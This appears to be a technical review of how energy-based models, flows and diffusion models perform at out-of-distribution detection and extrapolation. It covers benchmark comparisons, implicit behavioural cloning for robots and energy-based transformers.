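As of 2024, the best-supported explanation is that simple foreign images occupy a region of very small volume, where a model can assign high density but almost no total probability. This fits the evidence that models overrate simpler images rather than more complex ones, that house numbers don't appear among the samples, and that density correlates strongly with compressed size. Entropy, compressed size and intrinsic dimension all measure how small the region is. Background statistics are a special case, since large areas of black make an image easy to compress.

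Intrinsic dimension is probably too narrow as a general cause. Nalisnick and colleagues found that moving every pixel part of the way towards grey raises an image's likelihood. Moving the pixels this way shrinks the variation in each direction, and therefore the volume the images occupy, but leaves the number of directions in which they can vary unchanged. In practice the estimated dimension might also fall, because the variation in some directions would drop below the threshold.

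Small volume makes the failure possible, but it doesn't explain why the model assigns high density to the foreign data. The most likely reason, at least for flows, is the local patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues describe. Training doesn't remove this high density because maximum likelihood penalizes it only weakly.

Researchers agree less on whether to call this an estimation error. Kamkari and colleagues object to that label because a flow trained on FashionMNIST gives MNIST digits a higher density than images it generates itself. The flow's density is exact for those generated images, so poor fit cannot explain the difference. But this only shows that the flow's distribution has a small, dense region around the digits, not that the true distribution of clothing has one. Kamkari and colleagues themselves assume that the true density there is close to zero. If so, the flow is wrong about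 digits, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

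## Do energy-based models detect foreign inputs better than other density models?

EBMs trained on CIFAR-10 usually distinguish house-number images from CIFAR-10 images better than flows and autoregressive models do. But they still tend to assign higher density to simple images, and their advantage is small and inconsistent across a wider range of tests. Detection improves much more when researchers fit the energy to a classifier's features instead of raw pixels.

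### The early results on CIFAR-10

*Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) reported that EBMs detect foreign images better than the models Nalisnick and colleagues had tested. Du and Mordatch trained an EBM on CIFAR-10 without labels and used its density to separate CIFAR-10 test images from five other sets. The table gives AUROCs. The blends are mixtures of two CIFAR-10 images.

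| Other images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Flat-colour images | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blends | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Only the EBM's average is better than chance, but all three averages include a perfect score on noise. Without the noise row, the EBM averages 0.53 and the other two models average 0.34 and 0.28. The EBM gives a flat-colour image a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image in 70% of pairs. Like the other two models, it is therefore biased towards simple images, but less strongly.

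Du and Mordatch offer two explanations for the EBM's advantage. One is that the negative samples used in training remove low-energy regions where there are no data. The other is that an EBM can score the whole image at once. An autoregressive model predicts one value at a time, which makes it hard to keep the whole image coherent. A flow has to transform one connected distribution to cover separate groups of images, which leaves some density in the gaps between them. Du and Mordatch did not test the two explanations separately, and the three models differ in both architecture and training.

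If the first explanation is right, better negative samples should give better detection. Du and Mordatch made this argument with two colleagues in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020), where they credit their better detection results to a sampler that explores more of the energy's low regions. *Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching* (2023) collects AUROCs for several EBMs trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, including VAEBM, which combines an EBM with a variational autoencoder:

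| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Mordatch | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| VERA | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| VAEBM | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Improved contrastive divergence | 0.91 | 0.83 | – |
| Dual-MCMC teaching | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Results improved steadily on house numbers, as the argument implies they should, but not on CIFAR-100, the only near-OOD set in the table. The newest model scores 0.64 on CIFAR-100, well below an older model's 0.83. VERA scores most faces as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 images. The models also use different networks, so the table cannot show how much of any gain comes from the negative samples.

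### A controlled comparison with flows

Elflein and colleagues trained the same kind of network with three methods: contrastive divergence, VERA and sliced score matching. Their baselines were the energy score of an ordinary classifier built on the same kind of network, and a normalising flow, which needs its own architecture.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and two tabular datasets of measurements, Segment and Sensorless Drive. For the tabular data, one or two classes were removed before training and used as foreign data. These classes and the foreign photographs, digits and letters served as natural outliers, which test whether the model recognises content. Noise, constant inputs and images with unscaled pixels served as artificial outliers, which test whether the model's density drops for inputs far from the data.

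Compared with the classifier's energy, AUC-PR was 62.9% higher for contrastive divergence, 55.0% higher for VERA and 36.4% higher for score matching. Compared with the flows, it was only 11.9% higher for contrastive divergence and 4.3% higher for VERA, and it was 4.3% lower for score matching.

These are relative changes, so they give extra weight to tests on which the baseline did very badly. The scores themselves, which the table averages over the natural outliers for each training set, are less favourable to EBMs. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, random guessing scores about 50% and the lowest possible score is 30.7%.

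| Training data | Classifier energy | Flow | Contrastive divergence | VERA | Score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (5 foreign sets) | 56% | 56% | 57% | 56% | 52% |
| FashionMNIST (3 foreign sets) | 67% | 68% | 53% | 74% | 61% |
| Segment | 33% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 79% |
| Sensorless Drive | 33% | 94% | 73% | 46% | 67% |

All five methods are close to chance on CIFAR-10, and the flow is best on the tabular data. The EBMs' large gains over the classifier come mostly from the tabular data and the artificial outliers, where the classifier's energy often gets close to the lowest possible score. Averaged over all twenty tests, natural and artificial, the flow scores highest (78%), followed by contrastive divergence (75%), VERA (72%), score matching (62%) and the classifier (47%).

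The EBMs' results also vary widely between training runs. Contrastive divergence scored 60.7% on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points. VERA's standard deviation was over 21 points on each of the three natural foreign sets for FashionMNIST. A difference of a few points between an EBM and a flow is therefore little evidence that one detects foreign inputs better.

The selection procedure may even have favoured the EBMs. Elflein and colleagues selected models by their AUC-PR on validation outliers, which came from some of the same datasets as the test outliers. They used likelihood, which requires no foreign data, to decide when to stop training the flows.

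The EBM trained on FashionMNIST with contrastive divergence repeated the likelihood failure almost exactly. It scored 31.7% on MNIST, one point above the minimum, so it rated nearly every digit as more familiar than the clothes. Kim and Ye found a similar failure with short sampling chains. Their detector accepted 97.7% of digits as in-distribution.

### Which features an energy learns

A flow has to preserve every detail of an image because its transformation is invertible, whereas an EBM reduces the image to one number and can discard details that don't matter. This freedom isn't enough to solve the problem, since EBMs have not consistently beaten flows. Elflein and colleagues suspected that EBMs learn the same local pixel patterns as flows, and ran several experiments to check.

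Averaging the pixels of noise images in larger and larger blocks, which makes the images smoother, raised their density under the EBM trained without labels, but not under an EBM trained with labels. Serrà and colleagues had found that other density models also gave smoother images higher densities. In a second experiment, pictures of clothes were altered to increase their density. Under the model without labels, the pictures became almost indistinguishable from one another, while under the model with labels they mostly still looked like members of their class.

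Adding labels, with the same two-part objective as JEM, improved AUC-PR on natural outliers by 29.61% on average. On artificial outliers it reduced AUC-PR by 11.74%, because a heavily weighted classification term can make the density grow with distance from the data. Most of the gain on natural outliers came from FashionMNIST and the tabular data. For CIFAR-10, labels changed the results by −10.8% with contrastive divergence, +7.3% with score matching and −1.2% with VERA.

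Elflein and colleagues got much better results by training the EBM on a trained classifier's features, the outputs of its convolutional layers, instead of on images. This improved AUC-PR by 53.65% on natural outliers and 10.98% on artificial ones. For CIFAR-10, the gain on natural outliers was about 50% with every training method. With score matching, AUC-PR on CIFAR-100 rose from 53.8% to 84.7%, compared with 62.8% for the classifier's own energy score. The features therefore hold useful information about foreign images that the classifier's energy score does not capture.

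These features don't make the detector reliable far from the data. When Elflein and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 models images with unscaled pixels, AUC-PR was lower with features than without them for all three methods. For contrastive divergence and VERA it fell to 30.69%, which means both detectors ranked every such image as more familiar than the real data. An energy fitted to features still depends on how the feature extractor extrapolates, and unscaled pixels probably produce features far larger than any seen in training.

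Last, they added bottlenecks, which compress each network block's output to a fifth of its size. They report gains on natural outliers of 15% to 20% for CIFAR-10 and 2% to 68% for FashionMNIST. The scores in their appendix don't support the CIFAR-10 figures. Adding bottlenecks changed the average score over the five foreign sets from 57.1% to 55.9% for contrastive divergence, from 51.8% to 52.7% for score matching, and from 56.2% to 56.5% for VERA. On FashionMNIST, bottlenecks clearly helped contrastive divergence, raising its score from 53.0% to 68.8%.

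The training objective and the inputs seem to matter more than the freedom to choose any energy function. Local patterns account for much of an image's likelihood, so an unlabelled model can fit the data well without representing what the image shows. Features from a classifier have already discarded many of these patterns. Elflein likewise concludes that plain EBMs have no inherent advantage over other density estimators on most datasets.

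### Correcting a simple density of features

Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also fit an energy to a classifier's features, but they start from an existing detector. Their method, HEAT, leaves the classifier unchanged and writes the energy of a feature vector z as

E(z) = E_prior(z) + E_residual(z).

The prior is a simple energy, such as that of a Gaussian mixture or the classifier's own energy score. The residual is a small neural network that corrects it:

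1. Draw feature vectors from the prior.
2. Move them with Langevin steps on the combined energy.
3. Lower the residual on real feature vectors and raise it at the end points of the chains.
4. Penalise the square of the residual, so that it doesn't override the prior.

The residual learns to raise the energy where the prior's density is too high and lower it where the density is too low. If the prior is Gaussian and the residual is made of ReLU units, the prior also acts as the quadratic term described earlier, making the energy rise far from the data. This rise depends on distance in feature space, so it can miss a foreign image whose features resemble those of the training data.

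Lafon and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six near- and far-OOD datasets. The Gaussian mixture detected far outliers better than the classifier's energy did, but it was worse on near ones. Adding a residual to the Gaussian mixture reduced its false positive rate by 4.7 points on near outliers and left it about the same on far ones. Adding a residual to the classifier's energy reduced the rate by 3.2 points on near outliers and 1.2 on far ones.

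The features are identical before and after the correction, so this test isolates what a trained energy adds. The benefit is real but modest, which suggests that the features and the simple prior account for most of the detection performance.

HEAT then combines several corrected energies into a single score:

(1/β) · log Σₖ exp(βEₖ).

If two detectors give an input energies of 2 and 6, the combined energy is 6.02 for β = 1 and 1.98 for β = −1. A positive β therefore flags an input if any detector gives it a high energy, while a negative β accepts it if any detector gives it a low energy. The full version of HEAT combines the classifier's energy with two Gaussian mixtures, one describing the average of each feature over the image and the other its standard deviation. The combined score improved detection further on both near and far outliers.

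### Trained energies in 2026

The large transformer EBM of October 2026 provides a test on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues hid the class label for 15% of training images, so the network also learned an energy that doesn't require a label, and they used this energy as the detection score. They compared it with a diffusion model (DiT) and two versions of a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion models. The second version, SiT-REPA, was trained to align its features with those of DINOv2, as the EBM was. The table gives AUROCs:

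| Other images | EBM | DiT | SiT | SiT-REPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.904 | 0.777 | 0.733 | 0.780 |
| Textures | 0.687 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.438 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.636 | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.481 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.549 |

All four models are trained on ImageNet, work on codes from the same autoencoder, and need one network pass per test image. The foreign sets vary in how closely they resemble ImageNet, but Lee and colleagues don't divide them into near and far. The EBM has the best average and a large lead on iNaturalist and textures, although DiT does slightly better on Places365.

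However, Lee and colleagues scored the other models differently, by adding noise to each image once and measuring the error in the model's prediction. This error takes little compute to calculate, but it is not a density. The result therefore shows that a trained energy can beat this score, but not that it beats the best detector one could build from a diffusion model.

Lee and colleagues argue that DINOv2 doesn't explain the EBM's advantage, because aligning SiT with DINOv2 did not improve detection. This is only partial evidence. The aligned SiT's score (SiT-REPA) measures errors in predicting fine detail, which may depend little on the aligned features, while the EBM computes its energy directly from its features. Testing the EBM without alignment would be more informative.

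Zemouri reports AUROCs between 96.8% and 98.35% for the MNIST model that combines an EBM with an autoencoder. These are the best values during training. Zemouri neither compares the model with another detector nor names the foreign dataset, so we can't tell whether the outliers were near or far. The best checkpoints for detection were often not the best for generating images, and the checkpoint with the largest energy gap between training and generated images often produced poor, repetitive digits. Du and Mordatch had found that detection improved along with training, but these results suggest that good samples are not a reliable sign of a good detector.

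The choice of score affects detection even when the network is fixed. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) compares three scores computed from one CIFAR-10 EBM on far outliers. The best averages an AUROC of 0.763 on house numbers and textures. Another score measures how far an image moves when it follows the energy downhill for 30 steps, and its AUROCs are only 0.218 and 0.301. Reversing this score would give 0.782 and 0.699, almost as good as the best one. The energy therefore contains information about the foreign images, but without examples of them a user would not know whether high or low scores indicate a foreign image.

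### Reconstruction errors from diffusion models

Diffusion models learn by denoising score matching and can also supply a likelihood, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) found that likelihood insufficient for detection. Its method, DiffPath, detects foreign inputs using the speed and curvature of the path along which the model turns an image into noise.

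A simpler score is the reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this score can prefer foreign images even when the denoiser is perfect for its training distribution. The average error on foreign data minus the average error on training data equals

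(lowest possible error on the foreign data − lowest possible error on the training data) + mismatch.

The mismatch is never negative, but the first difference can be negative if the foreign data are easier to denoise. Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4, the foreign data have mean zero and variance 0.25, and the noise has variance 1. The best denoiser for the training data multiplies its input by 0.8. Its average squared error is 0.80 on the training data but only 0.65 on the foreign data. The best denoiser for the foreign data would have an error of 0.20 on them, so the first difference is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, the mismatch is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, and their sum is −0.15. Entropy causes the same problem for likelihoods, because simple foreign data can score well even when the model fits them poorly.

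DUO also measures how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the noisy image. Suppose the training data lie on two parallel sheets and the foreign data lie halfway between them. With heavy noise, a noisy point could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser predicts the middle and reconstructs the foreign points best. But its prediction there is also very sensitive, because a small move towards either sheet changes which one is more likely. DUO measures this sensitivity with 32 random changes and adds it to the reconstruction error, after putting both on a common scale. All its settings are chosen without foreign data.

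Javid and colleagues tested DUO on all twelve pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. Its average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the next best method and 0.817 for DDPM-OOD, an established reconstruction method. All the methods were tested on the same pairs and used no labels, but none was a trained EBM. Most of the pairs are far-OOD. On the near-OOD pairs, DUO scored 0.876 when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, but only 0.657 the other way round. It scored just 0.544 when the model was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on faces, even though that pair looks easy to a person.

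### Detection from a hundred examples

Some detectors use a diffusion model trained on unrelated images. In the main tests of Rouzoumka and colleagues' *GEPC* (2026), all the diffusion-based scores are computed from the same fixed model of faces, so they differ only in how they are computed. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a face model, without retraining it, to detect foreign inputs for several other datasets. Each new task requires about 100 unlabelled in-distribution images.

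Their method adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and records the model's noise predictions εₜ. It reduces them to two numbers:

- the total size of the predictions, Σₜ‖εₜ‖²
- the total change between successive predictions, Σₜ‖εₜ₊₁ − εₜ‖²

The detector compares these values with those of the reference images and flags the test image if its values are far from all of theirs. It flags unusually small values as well as unusually large ones. Images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images are both foreign to a face model, but the detector can separate them as long as their values differ.

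The new method averaged 93.7% AUROC over twelve dataset pairs, against 93.1% for DiffPath and 47.9% for Du and Mordatch's EBM. The comparison is unfair to the EBM, because it was trained on CIFAR-10 and eight of the pairs had SVHN or CelebA as the in-distribution dataset. On the four pairs where CIFAR-10 was in-distribution, the new method averaged 83.7%, DiffPath 83.0% and the EBM 51.8%.

These averages depend mainly on far outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, the new method scored 54.7%, hardly better than chance, although Li and colleagues report 77.4% for the same pair elsewhere in the paper. Two numbers probably capture differences in smoothness and complexity much better than differences in content.

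Results from different papers are also hard to combine. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 for DDPM-OOD, while Li and colleagues report 0.085. A gap this large must come from how the two groups ran or scored the method, and it is far larger than most differences between competing detectors. A fair ranking of EBMs and diffusion models would need the same training data, the same test sets and the strongest available score for each model.

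## Does predicting by minimising an energy change how a model extrapolates?

An ordinary network computes its prediction directly, as y = f(x). One kind of implicit model instead learns an energy E(x, y) for each input-output pair and returns the y with the lowest energy. This changes the shape of the extrapolation, because the prediction can jump or level off where an ordinary ReLU network would continue in a straight line. Evidence that minimising an energy also makes extrapolation more accurate is limited to a few tasks. The lowest energy doesn't necessarily rise when the input is unfamiliar, so it is not a reliable out-of-distribution score.

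### How Implicit Behavioral Cloning works

Behavioural cloning trains a robot to imitate recorded demonstrations. The input x is an observation, such as a camera image, and the output y is an action. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, replaced the usual explicit network with an energy E(x, y). In the simplest version, a training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of demonstrated pairs (x, y).
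2. For each pair, draw counterexample actions ỹ₁, ỹ₂ and so on, typically 256 of them, uniformly from a box. The box covers the range of the demonstrated actions plus about 5% on each side.
3. Lower the InfoNCE loss, −log [exp(−E(x, y)) / (exp(−E(x, y)) + Σⱼ exp(−E(x, ỹⱼ)))].

The loss trains the network to pick the demonstrated action out of a list that also contains counterexamples. If the demonstrated action has energy 1 and three counterexamples have energies 2, 3 and 4, a softmax over the negative energies gives the demonstrated action a probability of 64%. The loss is the negative natural log of that probability, 0.44. This is ranking noise-contrastive estimation with uniform noise.

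The model chooses an action by searching for the minimum energy. When actions have few dimensions, it draws up to 16,384 random actions from the box and computes their energies. It then resamples them in proportion to exp(−E), adds noise, and repeats this with less noise. After three rounds it returns the action with the lowest energy. This search stops working beyond about five dimensions. For larger action spaces, Florence and colleagues either trained a separate energy network for each dimension or used Langevin dynamics to draw the counterexamples and find the minimum.

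### What happened outside the data

Florence and colleagues first fitted functions of one variable, using almost identical ReLU networks for the explicit and implicit models. Where the data jumped, the implicit model jumped too, but the explicit model is continuous, so it passed through every value in between. When the training outputs were pure noise, the implicit model behaved much like a nearest-neighbour rule, with a short sloping segment around each training point.

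Outside the training interval, the implicit models "often" continued the straight segment nearest the edge of the data. This observation is based on plotted curves, without an error measurement. Explicit ReLU networks do the same, so the plots show a clear difference between implicit and explicit models at jumps but not outside the training interval.

A test in which networks had to report the coordinates of a small green dot in an image gives better evidence of a difference. With ten training images, the explicit network failed both between and beyond the training positions. With 30, it interpolated reasonably well but still extrapolated badly. The implicit network did well in both regions, and with few training images its test error was 10 to 100 times lower than the explicit network's. Each image has only one correct answer, so the gain can't come from handling several valid outputs. But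 locating a dot is a very simple task, and the experiment doesn't establish why the implicit network did better.

### What the theorems guarantee

Florence and colleagues also proved that minimising a continuous energy can represent functions that no continuous explicit network can. Let F be a function that may return several values for one input, and let its graph be the set of pairs (x, y) where y is a value of F at x. Theorem 1 applies if the graph contains its own boundary points, so at a jump F must include the values on both sides. There is then a continuous energy whose minimisers at each x are exactly the values of F at x.

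The proof uses the distance from (x, y) to the graph as the energy, which is zero on the graph and positive everywhere else. This distance changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so a gently sloping energy can produce an abrupt jump in the prediction.

Theorem 2 allows for errors in the energy. If a network approximates twice the distance to the graph of F to within ε, the predicted pair lies within ε of the graph. Suppose F steps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, and ε is 0.01. At x = 1.005 the model may still return 0, because (1.005, 0) is only 0.005 from the graph, but it cannot return 0.5. The theorem does not guarantee that the model can return every value of F. When F has several values at the same x, a tiny error can make the energy lower near one of them than near the rest, and the model then never returns the others.

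Both theorems concern what a network can represent. Florence and colleagues state that the theorems do not show that training will find such an energy, and that finding its minimum may itself be hard. Neither theorem implies that the model will extrapolate correctly. Theorem 1 holds for every possible continuation of F beyond the data, so it gives no reason to expect the right one. The proof of Theorem 2 relies on an approximation result for neural networks that covers only bounded regions, so it gives no guarantee over an unbounded range of inputs.

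### Following a line, then jumping

A small example shows what a piecewise affine energy can do. Suppose the data satisfy y = x for x between 0 and 1, the search covers y from −2 to 10, and the network has learned

E(x, y) = min(|y − x|, |y + 1| + 2 − x/2).

The first part is a valley along the data. The second is a spurious valley at y = −1. Its lowest energy is at least 1.5 for every training input, so it doesn't affect predictions on those inputs.

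| x | Floor of the valley y = x | Floor of the valley y = −1 | Prediction | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

The prediction follows the line until x = 4 and then jumps to −1. The lowest energy stays at zero well outside the data and then falls, so a detector that flags high energies would score x = 10 as more familiar than the training inputs.

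After the jump, the prediction stays constant. Any ReLU energy with one input and one output also gives a constant prediction far enough out, if the search for y stays within a fixed interval. The creases of the energy are straight lines, and a slanted one eventually leaves the interval. Far enough out, only creases parallel to the x-axis remain, so by continuity the energy has the form ax + h(y). The same y minimises h for every x, so the prediction is constant, while the lowest energy changes by a for each unit of x. An explicit ReLU network would continue along a straight line instead.

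Training does not determine a, because adding any function c(x) to the energy leaves the loss unchanged, as with a plain classifier's energy score. The loss fits p(y | x), the distribution of actions for a given observation, which contains no information about how common that observation is. In the construction behind Theorem 1, the lowest energy is zero for every input, familiar or not.

*IIFL* (2023), a paper on robots that learn from several human supervisors, uses a different signal. It measures how far apart two energy functions' action distributions are for the same observation, using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both c(x) and the normalising constants cancel here. However, the divergence would still be small if both models extrapolated wrongly in the same way.

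Fitting a joint energy to observations and actions would also give a measure of how unfamiliar an observation is. Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* because it let them keep a replay buffer of past samples. The model fitted the training data within a few epochs but predicted very poorly for new observations. Ta and colleagues explain that joint training treats every unseen observation as a negative sample. This gives unseen observations the high energy a detector needs, but a robot also needs the energy to rank possible actions correctly, and there are no demonstrations for those observations from which the model could learn the ranking.

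### Results on robots

The implicit models did much better than explicit ones on a real robot arm. The explicit model learned by minimising squared error, and each figure is the mean success rate over 60 trials:

| Task | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Push a red block, then a green one, into their targets | 35.0% | 85.0% |
| Push both blocks into either target, in any order | 55.0% | 88.3% |
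| Insert a block with 1 mm tolerance | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| Sort eight blocks by colour | 19.6% | 48.3% |

Training with squared error pushes a model towards the average of the demonstrated actions, which is a bad choice when people sometimes go left and sometimes right. Another explicit baseline, which outputs a mixture of Gaussians, matched the implicit model's 100% success rate in simulated pushing when both received the block's position. With camera images, the mixture model succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 100% for the implicit model and 87% for the model trained with squared error.

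Another simulated task tests how models handle an abrupt switch. A particle has to reach one goal and then head for a second, with a new start and new goals in every test. As the number of dimensions grows, the 2,000 demonstrations become sparser and the tests lie farther from them. Implicit models reached 95% success in up to 16 dimensions, and explicit ones in up to eight. This suggests that implicit models generalise better, but the task doesn't show whether they extrapolate better or just represent the switch better.

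The results were mixed on D4RL, a benchmark for learning control from recorded behaviour. On the seven tasks with human demonstrations, the implicit model beat the explicit one on four. It scored 3.37 to the explicit model's 1.76 on one kitchen task, but −133 to −38 on hammering. When Florence and colleagues used the benchmark's rewards to train both models mostly on the better half of the demonstrations, the implicit model won all seven. On 15 further tasks with simulated walking and hopping bodies, the explicit model won 11. Florence and colleagues had tuned their settings for the human tasks. Also, most of the demonstrations for the 15 further tasks came from trained agents whose policies were explicit and continuous, so an implicit model had less to gain.

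### Why later researchers struggled to train these models

Other groups often failed to get good results from the method. Ta and colleagues found that its Langevin formula scales the noise by the step size λ, when the correct factor is √λ. With λ = 0.01, the noise is ten times too small. Correcting the formula did not help, and the incorrect version seemed to work better. To improve generalisation, they recommended maximising the mutual information between observations and actions, which measures how much one reveals about the other, but said this might not be enough.

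*Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (Singh, Tu and Sindhwani, 2023) proved that the loss is biased unless the counterexamples are uniform. With any other distribution q, the learned exp(−E) is proportional to p(y | x)/q(y | x), not to p(y | x). Suppose the correct actions follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and the counterexamples follow a Gaussian with mean 0, both with variance 1. The energy is then −y plus a constant, so the model always chooses the largest action the search allows.

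Uniform counterexamples avoid the bias but become too easy to tell from real actions in high dimensions. With two action dimensions, about 10 out of 256 uniform samples differ from a central action by less than a tenth of the range in each dimension. With 12 dimensions, the expected number is about one millionth. The network learns little from such easy counterexamples, as with pixel noise for images, and the gradient almost vanishes. Singh and colleagues corrected the loss for the density of the counterexamples and trained a normalising flow to supply realistic ones. They report that the resulting energy models matched or outperformed diffusion models in planning paths around obstacles and pushing blocks.

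The diffusion models come from *Diffusion Policy*, by Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023). Their method also adjusts an action in several steps to lower its energy, but it learns the energy's gradient by denoising and doesn't need to estimate a normalising constant. When they trained implicit models, the loss fell smoothly while the success rate fluctuated, which made it hard to choose a checkpoint. The table gives simulation results averaged over the last ten checkpoints. LSTM-GMM is an explicit recurrent network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians.

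| Task | Implicit | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Move a can | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Fit a square nut | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Hang a tool | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The implicit model beats the explicit one only on the last task. Chi and colleagues adapted this task from the original paper and scored it by how much of the target the block covers. On a harder version with a real robot, the success rates were 0% for the best implicit model, 20% for LSTM-GMM and 95% for diffusion. The diffusion model also plans several actions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss. But the diffusion model's success makes it unlikely that descending an energy is itself the problem.

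Later results are modest. In a course project, *Towards Improving Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via MCMC Methods*, Qi, Sun and Zhang (2024) trained models to roll out simulated dough and tested them on ten new configurations, some with more extreme sizes and distances than in training. The explicit model scored 0.48, and the implicit one 0.50 with random search and 0.65 with Langevin dynamics.

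Antonelo, Couto and Möller (2025), in *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities*, trained driving models in one simulated town and tested them in another. They made counterexamples by adding noise to the expert's actions, which worked better than sampling them uniformly. Singh and colleagues' result implies that the energy-based model should then favour actions that are rare overall, because its energy measures how likely an action is relative to the usual mix of actions. The energy-based model learned that a car at a junction can turn either way, which the explicit model missed. But the explicit model reached higher driving scores sooner, although those scores did not measure whether a model represented several options.

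### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, applied implicit prediction to language, video and images. Their energy function is a transformer that takes a context x and a candidate prediction ŷ. For text, ŷ is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word). Training works as follows:

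1. Start from a random ŷ.
2. Take several steps ŷ ← ŷ − α∇E(x, ŷ), where the gradient is with respect to ŷ.
3. Compare the final ŷ with the correct answer, using an ordinary prediction loss.
4. Adjust the network by differentiating through all the steps.

Training requires no negative samples. A trained model can take more minimisation steps, or start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest energy.

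Predicting by minimising an energy may help a model extrapolate because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A network that has learned to check a path through a small maze might also be able to check one through a larger maze. But this works only if the learned energy, which is itself a network, extrapolates correctly. Dai and Du describe an earlier method, IRED, that extrapolates on some puzzles, including Sudokus harder than those in its training set. It minimises a series of energies from smooth to sharp and takes more steps on harder problems.

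On text from outside the training data, extra computation improved the energy-based transformer's perplexity by up to 29%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each token. An ordinary transformer gained nothing because it makes one pass per token and can't use extra computation. Across five datasets, the gain grew roughly in line with how unfamiliar the data were. Gladstone and colleagues measured unfamiliarity as a dataset's perplexity divided by the perplexity on the training corpus. This ratio also rises when text is harder to predict for other reasons, so the trend may show that extra computation helps more on difficult text, whether or not it is unfamiliar.

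The gains also depend on how the step size α is set during training. When it was random, more steps combined with several starting points improved perplexity by 18.7% on a test with nested brackets. When it was fixed, the gain was 0.19%, and extra steps alone made the predictions slightly worse.

The evidence is stronger where the models perform similarly on the training distribution. An energy-based transformer had a worse perplexity than an ordinary transformer on the training corpus (33.4 against 31.4) but a better one on three of four other datasets, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6). In image denoising, Gladstone and colleagues trained an energy-based model and a diffusion transformer at one noise level and tested them at that level and at double it. The energy-based model's mean squared error was 14% lower at the training level and 58% lower at the higher one.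 The denoising experiment tests extrapolation, but only along one simple dimension, the noise level.

The energy was higher for tokens that were hard to predict, such as "fox", than for easy ones such as "the". Training doesn't require this pattern, because the steps depend only on the gradient with respect to ŷ, so c(x) is again unconstrained. Even if the pattern is reliable, a hard token in familiar text is different from an unfamiliar input.

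Gladstone and colleagues report that badly chosen step sizes make training unstable, that training and prediction take more computation than in an ordinary transformer, and that they tested no model above 800 million parameters. The models also do poorly when there are many valid answers, probably because training shapes the energy into a single bowl around one correct answer. Handling such cases was a main reason to use implicit prediction for robots. There seems to be no published independent replication of the language results, and follow-up work such as *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) has instead extended the approach to recurrent reasoning models.

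## Would a perfect density model solve the detection problem?

An exact density model would make no estimation or extrapolation errors, but it could still assign higher density to out-of-distribution data than to the training data. Density measures how concentrated the training distribution is around an input. Whether the input is out-of-distribution also depends on where out-of-distribution data fall, which the training distribution does not determine.

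Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, foreign data follow a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation, and the model's density is exact. The foreign inputs lie closer to the peak, so their log-density is 1,152 nats higher on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to turn such an average into a bound for individual inputs. If the log-density of a foreign input exceeds that of a training input by μ on average, and the difference has variance σ², the foreign input has the higher density with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Here σ² is 1,632, so the exact density wrongly ranks the foreign input above the training input in at least 99.8% of pairs.

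### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that the ranking also depends on how we choose to describe the inputs. An invertible change of variables z = f(x) loses no information, but in one dimension the density becomes

p(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f brings them together.

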